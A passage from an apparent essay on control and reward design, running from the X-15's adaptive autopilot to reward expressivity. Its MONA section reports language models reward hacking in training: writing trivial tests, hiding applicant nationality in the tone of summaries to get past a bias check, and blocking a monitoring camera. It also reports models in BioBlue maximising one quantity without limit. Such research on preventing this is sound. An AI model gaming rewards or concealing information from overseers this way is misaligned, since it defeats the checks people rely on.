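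Most supersonic aircraft of the time looked up their gains from measurements of the air, which Gaines calls open-loop adaptation. Gregory objected in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar* (about 1960) that this required detailed knowledge of the aircraft's behaviour in all conditions, and air measurements that would not be available everywhere a space plane would fly. The US Air Force had begun looking in 1956 for autopilots that could adjust themselves by measuring their own performance.

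NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. An electronic model turned this command into the response the designers wanted from the aircraft. The model was a simple lag with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared the model's output with the measured rate and multiplied the difference by the gain. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, up to a critical gain at which the system was on the verge of instability.

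To find the critical gain, the designers arranged the circuits so that the hydraulic servo would be the first part to oscillate as the gain rose. A filter picked out this oscillation by its frequency, and the gain changer compared its amplitude with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, write the comparison as

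y = |G δ| − k,

where δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k is the reference. If y is positive, the oscillation is too strong and the gain goes down. If y is negative, the gain goes up. With no oscillation at all, y equals −k, so the gain keeps climbing until an oscillation appears. Gregory reports that in a similar system on an F-101 fighter the oscillation ran at 4 cycles per second and was about as small as the background noise. The pilots could not detect it.

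The MH-96 flew 65 times, on one of the three X-15s. The other two had fixed-gain systems, and NASA judged the adaptive aircraft superior to them outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a simulator, the adaptive aircraft stayed controllable even when engineers changed its aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it without assistance.

### When the oscillation stopped showing the margin

The designers wanted an aircraft that responded the same way everywhere. They used the highest stable gain as a proxy for this, and measured how close the gain was to that limit by the servo's oscillation. This measurement worked only if nothing else produced a signal at the same frequency and the oscillation always reached the gain changer.

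Neither condition always held. Pilot commands, turbulence, electrical noise and structural vibration could look like the oscillation, and the gain changer then lowered the gain when it should not have. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the control so much that the pilot switched to the manual thrusters.

The opposite error, too much gain, was more dangerous. The X-15's mechanical linkages had some slack, which absorbed small movements. The gain changer therefore detected no oscillation and raised the gain past its critical value, and the controls shook when a larger movement took up the slack. The same thing happened during descent from high altitude. The gain had risen to its maximum in thin air, and the slack delayed the oscillation that should have lowered it as the air thickened. Engineers found these problems on the ground simulator and reduced the shaking, but the gain still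 varied above and below its critical value in flight.

Large commands could also hide the oscillation by driving the electronics to their limits, where a circuit cannot pass on a small extra oscillation. The gain changer then detected less oscillation and raised the gain. The servo loop became unstable, and its oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as they could, then sustained itself. According to NASA, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights because the pitch axis was using all the available control. One of these incidents began with a rather modest command from the pilot when the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value.

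For most of the programme, departures from the critical gain were harmless. But the gain changer raised the gain whenever the sensor circuit registered no oscillation, whether because the gain was safely low or because the circuit had stopped detecting oscillations.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of the X-15 as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The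 aircraft drifted slowly to the right in yaw, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin.

After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Another 17 seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

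Dydek and colleagues attribute the accident to a change in the aircraft that the MH-96 could not adapt to. They worked without flight recordings, using the radio transcript and published descriptions of the controller. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifts about 15 degrees off its heading, departs from its path near the top and enters a spin, and the adaptive gain begins to oscillate. They conclude that the aircraft no longer matched the model the designers had assumed, and that adjusting the gain could not make up for this.

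They then replaced the MH-96 in the simulation with a modern adaptive controller that adjusts several parameters and accounts for actuators reaching their limits. The new controller completed the manoeuvre. Their claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller goes well beyond this result. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

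In their NASA analysis, Barshi and colleagues put more weight on people and displays, but also blame the MH-96 more directly for the break-up. They conclude that the arcing started the accident and left Adams without reliable control. His attitude indicator had two modes, and he seems to have responded to one as if it were the other. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good despite clear signs of malfunction, and an aborted mission would very likely have been recoverable. But the rapid oscillation of the control surfaces produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he took manual control of the thrusters.

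The NASA account of what caused the spin has better evidence. Barshi and colleagues show telemetry and a history of the MH-96's gains during the flight, and *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combines reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the control system. In both accounts, the MH-96 was oscillating in the final dive and made recovery impossible or much harder. Barshi and colleagues add that engineers already knew it tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain.

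According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control system for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the one on the X-15.

### Setpoints in living bodies

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its body temperature. He proposed that an animal has two feedback loops. The first produces its ordinary reactions to its surroundings. The second acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits, and it changes those reactions at random until the variable returns.

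Ashby used this principle to build the homeostat, a machine made of four connected units with pivoted magnets. When a magnet swung too far, a switch selected new electrical settings for that unit. Gaines distinguishes such random changes from hill-climbing because they follow no rule based on how earlier policies performed. A band is enough for this kind of search, which needs only a criterion for when to start and stop.

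Random search is slow if all the variables have to succeed at once. Suppose ten essential variables each have an even chance of returning to their bands when the machine draws new settings. If one failure means redrawing all ten, success takes 1,024 draws on average. If the variables are independent and each keeps its setting once in its band, success takes about five rounds on average.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) connected setpoints to reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*. They define an animal's drive, D, as a measure of how far its internal state H is from the setpoint. The reward for an event is the reduction in drive that it causes:

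r = D(H before) − D(H after).

Suppose an animal's body temperature has a setpoint of 37 °C and its drive is the squared distance from that setpoint. Warming from 36 to 36.5 °C reduces the drive from 1 to 0.25 and earns a reward of 0.75. Warming from 36.5 to 37 °C earns only 0.25, and warming from 37 to 37.5 °C earns −0.25. The same half degree of warming earns less as the animal approaches the setpoint, and the reward is negative beyond it.

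The formula resembles potential-based shaping, with minus the drive as the potential but no discount factor inside the reward. That omission matters. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so when γ is below 1 it collects the most reward by minimising the discounted sum of its later drives. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence between seeking reward and staying close to the setpoint.

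With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an animal at 36 °C that warms up to 37 °C in one step and stays there earns a total reward of 1. If it waits three steps first, it earns 0.73. If it keeps warming up and cooling down forever, it earns about 0.53, so it gains nothing by making itself cold in order to warm up again. With γ = 1, the total reward is the initial drive minus the final drive, so an animal that waits an hour before warming up does as well as one that acts at once. An animal with several needs also requires a rule for weighing one setpoint against another.

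### Language models with targets to hold

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to such targets when the instructions describe them. In their BioBlue tests, a model repeatedly reads the state of a small simulated world as text and chooses an action. Some tasks require it to hold one quantity near a target, where too much is as bad as too little, and others require it to hold several at once.

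The models often started well, and in some runs they succeeded to the end. In others, after a period of success, they began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the rest, and they usually did not recover. Pihlakas and colleagues found this especially in tasks with several or competing objectives. They interpret it as a tendency to maximise a single quantity even when the models seem to understand the target.

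The tests better support the narrower conclusion that describing a bounded target does not guarantee bounded behaviour. The target was in the instructions, and the models had not necessarily been trained on rewards that penalised excess, so the results do not show how an agent would behave after training on a homeostatic reward like Keramati and Gutkin's. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

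### Are bounded targets safer?

A good argument for bounded targets is that an agent that maximises speed can always use a bigger engine, while one that holds 20 m/s has no use for it once its engine is strong enough for the hills. An agent that stops at a moderate value is also less likely to reach the extreme conditions in which anything the designer left out of the score matters most.

But a bound on the score does not limit what the agent does to reach it. The MH-96's target was a small oscillation of fixed size. When slack or saturation hid the oscillation, the system raised the gain as persistently as if it had been maximising gain.

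Another objection is that, even when the measurement is good, an agent that maximises its expected score and faces no penalty for effort always has a reason to keep checking. Suppose it scores 1 if the car's true speed is within the band and 0 if it is not, and it is 99 per cent sure that the speed is within the band, perhaps because it is unsure of the size of the tyres. By timing a kilometre and correcting any fault it finds, the agent could reduce the doubt to 0.1 per cent, which raises its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999. Another check that reduces the doubt tenfold adds 0.0009, and the next adds 0.00009, so the gains shrink but never reach zero.

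The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an artificial agent whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still recount them, inspect them and build better equipment for doing so, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. The argument depends on the agent maximising the probability of success. The speed loop doesn't maximise that probability. When its error is zero, it leaves the throttle unchanged, and it has no representation of its own uncertainty to reduce.

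A designer who does need an agent that reasons about probabilities can penalise effort. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the first is worth making, because it adds 0.009, and the second is not. The designer could also let the agent stop once it is 95 per cent sure, but Bostrom pointed out that any plan above the threshold is then acceptable, including an extreme one that the agent happens to consider first.

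The designer can also limit the means directly, for example by capping the gain. The MH-96 had such a cap, but it had to be high enough for the thin air at the top of a flight, so in denser air it allowed gains far above the critical value. A cap that varied with air density would have needed the air measurements that the engineers had built the MH-96 to do without.

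## Over what period results are added up, and with what weights

The tuning loop averages the squared error over each minute of driving, so an error in the first second counts as much as an equal error in the last. A different period or different weights can change which of two gains ranks higher, even if the sensor, the target and the driving stay the same.

### Adding up the error after a step

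Control engineers compared such rules on the step response, because the error then starts at a known size and, in a stable system, dies away. Their usual test case was a second-order system, one with two interacting stored quantities. They subtract the output from the target, the reverse of the sign convention used for the car, so after a step of size 1 the error e starts at +1. It then follows

e″ + 2z e′ + e = 0,

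where e′ is the rate of change of e, and e″ the rate of change of e′. The damping ratio z determines how the error dies away. At z = 0 the output swings about the target forever, and at z = 1 or above it never overshoots. The unit of time makes the natural frequency 1, so an undamped swing takes 2π units.

The simplest score is the integral of the error over all time, which for this system is exactly 2z. Minimising it pushes the damping ratio z towards zero, because each overshoot makes the error negative and cancels part of the positive error before it. At z = 0.01 the score is only 0.02, although the output oscillates about 16 times before the swings shrink to 37 per cent of their original size.

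Squaring the error stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. The integral of squared error is z + 1/(4z), which is lowest at z = 0.5, where the output overshoots by 16 per cent. At z = 0.7 the integral is only 6 per cent higher and the overshoot is 5 per cent. The designer can also integrate the absolute error, either as it is or multiplied by the time since the step.

| Damping z | Overshoot | Error | Squared error | Absolute error | Time × absolute error |
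|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 2.94 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.99 |
| 1 | none | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Graham and Lathrop (1953), in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, compared eight integrals of this kind for the US Air Force. They wanted a single figure of merit because the usual measures conflict. Less damping brings the output to the target sooner but increases the overshoot. They found that the integrals of absolute error and time-weighted absolute error are both lowest at a damping of about 0.7, which engineers already considered best. They rejected the integral of signed error, with or without time weighting, because both versions are lowest at zero damping.

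Weighting errors by time makes sense because no controller can avoid the error just after a step. According to O'Reilly's *The ITAE Performance Criterion for Optimizing the Transient Response*, an extract from a control textbook, the time-weighted score does not penalise large, unavoidable initial errors but does penalise long transients.

### Usefulness, uniqueness and selectivity

Cooper and colleagues judged an index by its usefulness, uniqueness and selectivity. The table illustrates all three, selectivity most clearly. When the damping changes from 0.7 to 0.5, the absolute error rises by 6 per cent and the time-weighted score by 48 per cent. If random disturbances alter each score by 10 per cent, a tuning loop will usually detect the rise in the time-weighted score but often miss the rise in the absolute error.

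An index fails the test of uniqueness if different settings satisfy it equally well. Only one damping value minimises the squared error, but dampings of 0.25 and 1 both give a squared error of 1.25, even though the first produces an overshoot of 44 per cent and the second produces none. A designer who tolerates a squared error of up to 1.25 therefore accepts both values and every value between them.

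A score that gives sensible results on one system may not do so on another. On a third-order system, Graham and Lathrop found that squared and absolute error no longer identified a clear best setting, while the time-weighted score still did. They used an analogue computer to search for the best settings of systems up to eighth order. They hoped to find a regular pattern that would let them extend the list of settings, but found none. On another type of second-order system, the time-weighted score kept improving as the damping rose, so they chose a damping value of 1.6, beyond which the improvement was negligible. They judged a score partly by whether the response it rated best looked fast and steady. The Purdue reviewers also recommended the time-weighted score for general use.

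Cooper and colleagues had an objection to these tables of best settings. Graham and Lathrop varied each coefficient of the equation separately, whereas a physical adjustment usually changes several at once. Suppose the engine of the car takes about a second to build up force. With time in seconds, the error then follows

e″ + e′ + Ke = 0.

The gain K now sets both the natural frequency, √K, and the damping, 1/(2√K). At K = 0.5 the damping is 0.71, almost exactly the recommended value. But a tuning loop would not stay there. After a step of 1 m/s, the squared error adds up to

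½(1 + 1/K),

which falls from 1.5 at K = 0.5 to 0.625 at K = 4, where the car overshoots by 44 per cent. The time-weighted score falls too, from 3.96 to 2.61. For every gain above 0.25 the oscillation dies away at the same rate, and a higher gain mainly makes it faster. Neither score penalises the number of swings, so the loop would go on raising the gain.

Boksenbom and Hood met a similar problem in 1950 when designing controllers for a jet engine. In *Automatic Control Systems Satisfying Certain General Criterions on Transient Behavior*, they derived each controller mathematically from the integral it should minimise. When the integral contained only the error in engine speed, the solution was to keep the error at zero at all times, which would require infinite temperatures. They therefore added an adjustable weight times the integral of how far the temperature exceeded its limits.

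The same remedy works for the car. The squared acceleration adds up to K/2, so if the designer adds it to the score with weight w, the total is lowest when the gain K is 1/√w. A weight of 4 gives a gain of 0.5, and a weight of 1/16 gives a gain of 4.

### Where the window begins and ends

These totals cover an infinite period, but a working controller can only add over a finite one. Cooper and colleagues advised choosing an end time late enough for the response to settle.

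Stopping the sum too early can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one second-order system has a damping of 0.1 and another has a damping of 1. Over all time, their squared errors add up to 2.6 and 1.25 respectively, so the well-damped system is better. Over the first 3 units of time, the totals are 1.13 and 1.22, so the lightly damped system scores better. It reaches the target sooner, and although it is 0.72 past the target when the window closes, its later swings are not counted.

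Boksenbom and Hood defined the period by events rather than by a fixed length of time. It starts when the engine begins to move from one operating level to another and ends when the engine reaches the new level. Outside disturbances must stay constant throughout because, they argued, no physically possible controller could prepare for an important disturbance that entered halfway through. For a car, the period could start when the driver changes the target speed and end when the car settles, with a new period starting whenever the slope changes.

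Time-weighted scores depend especially on a definite starting point. If nobody resets the clock, an error after an hour of driving counts 3,600 times as much as the same error after one second.

### Smoothing

A car on the road rarely gives the tuning loop a clean step. The loop can instead keep a running estimate and update it at every reading:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × reading.

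The latest reading has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. With a reading every 0.1 s, the estimate has a memory of about 1 s. If the loop keeps 0.99 of the old estimate at each reading instead of 0.9, the memory is about 10 s.

| Share kept | Random jitter of 0.2 m/s becomes | Time to register 90% of a sudden change | Lag while the car gains 0.2 m/s each second |
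|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.046 m/s | 2.2 s | 0.18 m/s |
| 0.99 | 0.014 m/s | 22.9 s | 1.98 m/s |

Making the memory ten times as long increases the delay tenfold but reduces noise only by a factor of about three, because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of results averaged.

Delay harms the speed loop more than the tuning loop. Suppose the car starts 2 m/s below its target, with a gain of 0.5 and an engine that responds at once. If the speed loop uses an estimate with a memory of 1 s, the car overshoots by about 0.13 m/s. With a memory of 10 s, the car passes the target after about two seconds, while the estimate still shows a large shortfall, and overshoots by about 3 m/s. The tuning loop changes the gain only once a minute, so it can use the longer memory if it ignores the first 20 or 30 seconds after each change, when the estimate still includes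 results from the old gain.

The order of smoothing and squaring also matters. If a car keeps switching between 19.6 and 20.4 m/s, smoothing the error with a long memory and then squaring it gives almost zero, because the positive and negative errors cancel as they do in the plain integral. Squaring each error before smoothing prevents this.

### How many readings a comparison needs

The tuning loop's window must also be long enough to show which of two gains is better. Let σ be the random scatter of a single reading of the score, and suppose the true scores of two gains differ by a tenth of it. The average of n independent readings has a scatter of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a scatter of σ√(2/n). For the true difference to be twice that scatter,

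0.1σ = 2σ√(2/n), so n = 800

for each gain. Even then, the worse gain will come out ahead in about one comparison in 44.

At ten readings a second, 800 readings take only 80 seconds, but successive readings on the same hill are not independent. If the road gives the equivalent of one independent reading every 10 seconds, collecting 800 takes more than two hours for each gain. Detecting a difference half as large takes nearly nine. By then the driver may have unloaded the car, and the best gain may have changed. Trying both gains on the same stretch of road shortens the comparison, because much of the scatter from the road is common to both and cancels out.

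### Adjusting at every moment

Some adaptive systems do not average at all. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the MIT rule for aircraft in the late 1950s. It adjusts a parameter θ continuously in whichever direction reduces the squared error at that moment. The error e here is the aircraft's response minus the response of a reference model, and the rule is

rate of change of θ = −g × e × (change in e per unit change in θ),

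where g is the rate of adaptation. Unlike hill-climbing, the rule needs no trial changes, because a model of the aircraft supplies the last factor.

Suppose the controller multiplies the pilot's steady command u by θ, and the aircraft's response y behaves like the second-order system above with a damping of 0.5, so that it settles at θu. It should settle at u, so the best θ is 1. In the settled state e changes by u for each unit of θ, and the rule becomes

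rate of change of θ = −g u (y − u).

When g is small, y stays close to θu and θ moves steadily to 1. But the aircraft takes a few units of time to respond, so if g is large, the rule keeps raising θ to correct an error that its earlier changes are about to remove, and then lowers θ too far. The standard stability test shows that the system settles only if gu² is below 1. With g = 0.3, θ converges for a command of u = 1, where gu² is 0.3, but oscillates with growing, unbounded swings for u = 2, where gu² is 1.2.

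A designer could test such a controller on small commands and find the fault only when a pilot moves the stick further. Dividing the rate of adaptation by u² removes the dependence on the size of the command, but g still has a limit. The squared error at any moment reliably indicates the long-run error only if θ hardly changes while the aircraft is responding.

### Horizons, discount factors and averages

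An agent that plans has to add up results that have not happened yet, and again the designer chooses the period and the weights. Suppose the owner of a machine can save 1 at each step by skipping maintenance, from step 0 to step 49, and at step 50 a breakdown costs 100. With a discount factor of γ, skipping is worth

(1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ) − 100γ⁵⁰

compared with maintaining the machine.

| Criterion | Value of skipping | Better choice |
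|---|---|---|
| Total over the first 50 steps | +50 | skip |
| Total over the first 51 steps | −50 | maintain |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.97 | +4.3 | skip |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.98 | −4.6 | maintain |
| Long-run average per step, if the cycle repeats | −0.98 | maintain |

The decision changes at a discount factor of about 0.976. Discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98 correspond to planning roughly 33 and 50 steps ahead, though a designer could easily regard them as nearly the same.

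With a finite horizon, results beyond its end don't count, however large they are. Over the first 50 steps, skipping scores +50 whether the breakdown costs 100 or a million. At γ = 0.97, the breakdown keeps 22 per cent of its weight, so a cost of 1,000 would reverse the decision. If a finite horizon moves forward with the agent, the agent can also come to evaluate its earlier plans as mistakes. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the breakdown first enters its calculation around step 30, when it may be too late to repair the neglect. With a constant discount factor, the relative weights of two future steps never change, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan unless it learns something new.

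A discount factor can also represent the chance that a task continues. If a task has a 2 per cent chance of ending at each step, a reward t steps away has a 0.98ᵗ chance of arriving, so a discount factor of 0.98 weights each reward by that chance. But designers often choose the factor to keep an endless sum finite or to make training easier, and so decide how much the future matters without considering the agent's purpose. Different purposes may also call for different discount factors, which makes those purposes harder to combine.

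The discount factor applies per step, so the horizon it sets depends on the length of a step. With a reading every 0.1 s, a factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 10 seconds. If an engineer fits a sensor that reads every 0.01 s and keeps the same factor, the car's horizon shrinks to about 1 second. Restoring the original horizon takes a factor of about 0.999.

The average reward per step requires no discount factor and suits a process that repeats indefinitely, but it gives no weight to anything that happens only once. If the breakdown occurred once and the savings continued forever, skipping would average +1 per step however large the penalty for the breakdown. Two speed controllers that eventually settle at the same error have the same average, even if one oscillates violently for ten minutes first. To distinguish them, the designer must also compare the total reward on the way to the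 long-run average.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A longer horizon brings more consequences into the total, but this helps only if the evaluation function scores them correctly. It also gives an agent more steps in which to arrange an undeserved reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore shortens the horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

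Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

at each step. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer supplies the foresight, and the training algorithm passes no reward back from later steps to earlier ones. The agent can still learn to make useful preparations, but only those whose value the overseer can see in advance.

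Marklund and colleagues' three-state world helps explain why this can work. Their agent stayed on the stepping stone to collect the misplaced credit there again at every step. An agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from collecting that credit repeatedly. It compares the value of staying with the value of moving on, and moves on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, the one-step agent follows a best policy. If the approval comes from the expected rewards of an expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

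In three settings, they compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning given the same rewards. The first two settings used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training also gave the test-writing step the reward for the code, so writing easy tests increased the model's reward. After about 500 training steps, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back. This pattern appeared in ten training runs of each method. The researchers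 had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have affected what it learned.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this model's performance fell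 sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The task lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more than the extra steps subtract. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it learned to block the camera.

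They also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but did not settle on any, so this setting could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What the shorter horizon costs

The method depends on approval based on a prediction rather than on the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having an untrained copy of the model finish each case and using its result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again, even though the agent's horizon was still one step.

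Shortening the horizon does not prevent a hack that fits inside a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to keep steps small enough for an overseer to judge. The agent also loses good strategies that the overseer would not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who also thought it was a mistake would not have approved it.

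A longer horizon does not always bring a higher total. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, chooses the second path, and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with these two final totals to show why they can't give a general guarantee about intermediate horizons. An agent might also take the early steps of a long hack by accident, because those steps happen to be rewarded, and then need only a short horizon to exploit it.

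Some intermediate horizons worked in Camera Dropbox. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the researchers could safely use a longer horizon. A designer outside such an experiment would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

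In practice, overseers would have to learn what to approve, and a small follow-up suggests that this may be difficult. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) first checked the published results against the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent, with approval computed from an ideal policy, never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The best of these agents did not hack either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

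Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking may be due to too little training rather than good approval. Longer training could produce the intended behaviour, or camera blocking could return.

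## Which purposes can be written as a sum of rewards

Discounted and undiscounted totals both score each step separately and then add up the scores. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If this is true, a designer who has not found a reward for some purpose should keep looking. If it is false, some purposes have no correct reward, and an agent trained on rewards to pursue one of them will optimise something else.

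Which purposes can be written as a sum of rewards depends on what information the reward may use. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, so the same action in the same state gives the same reward, whatever happened before. The squared speed error is a Markov reward, and most reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are Markov.

### Keeping to one side of the road

Suppose a car alternates between two stretches of road, A and B, and can keep left or right on each. The car should use the same side on both stretches, but it can be either side. Let a and a′ be the rewards for keeping left and right on A, and b and b′ the rewards for keeping left and right on B.

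| Policy | Acceptable? | Total for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | yes | a + b |
| Always right | yes | a′ + b′ |
| Left on A, right on B | no | a + b′ |
| Right on A, left on B | no | a′ + b |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + a′ + b + b′, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable totals would add up to more, so no Markov reward can rank the policies this way. Discounting does not help, because it multiplies all rewards on A by one weight and all rewards on B by another, which keeps the two sums equal.

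The designer could settle for rewarding left with 1 and right with 0. The best policy, "always left", is then acceptable, but the mixtures score 1 and "always right" scores 0. If the car could not keep left on B, it would choose a dangerous mixture over always keeping right.

### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she writes. They let Alice state her task in three ways:

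- She can list the acceptable policies and reject all others.
- She can rank policies from better to worse, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- She can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or failing that a subgoal in under 20.

Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but Abel and colleagues prove that each kind also includes some that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is the opposite of the road problem, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

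A list of acceptable policies is easier to express if they need not all be equally good. Suppose the car may do anything except keep right on both stretches. If each stretch earns 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right, the three acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one scores 0. But if Alice insists that the acceptable policies have equal totals, the unacceptable one must have the same total too. The same-side task cannot be expressed whether or not the acceptable policies must score equally. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, though somebody must decide how to combine them.

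Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It needs a finite environment whose workings Alice knows. For each acceptable policy, and for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, it computes how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy's total reward is then a sum of the unknown state rewards, weighted by these visits. The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have the same total and the others to fall short of it by at least a margin ε. It uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

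In the road problem, let V be each acceptable total. Each of the two mixtures can then score at most V − ε, so together they can score at most 2V − 2ε. But their scores must add up to 2V, so ε cannot be above zero, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If Alice restricts the rewards to a finite set of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

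Abel and colleagues tested how common the failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, but the result is some evidence that the failures aren't limited to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

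How serious this is depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if the task is just one deterministic policy, there is always a Markov reward that makes it optimal, such as 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. They instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish better from worse among imperfect ones.

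### Five conditions on a purpose

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a purpose must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a purpose as preferences between histories, which are sequences of the agent's observations and actions, and between lotteries, which produce different histories with given probabilities. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onward, its lottery always ranks at least as high. The conditions are five axioms, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

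Completeness requires a judgement on every pair of lotteries, even if only that they are equally good. A purpose that includes both justice and mercy breaks this axiom if it provides no way to compare a gain in one with a loss in the other.

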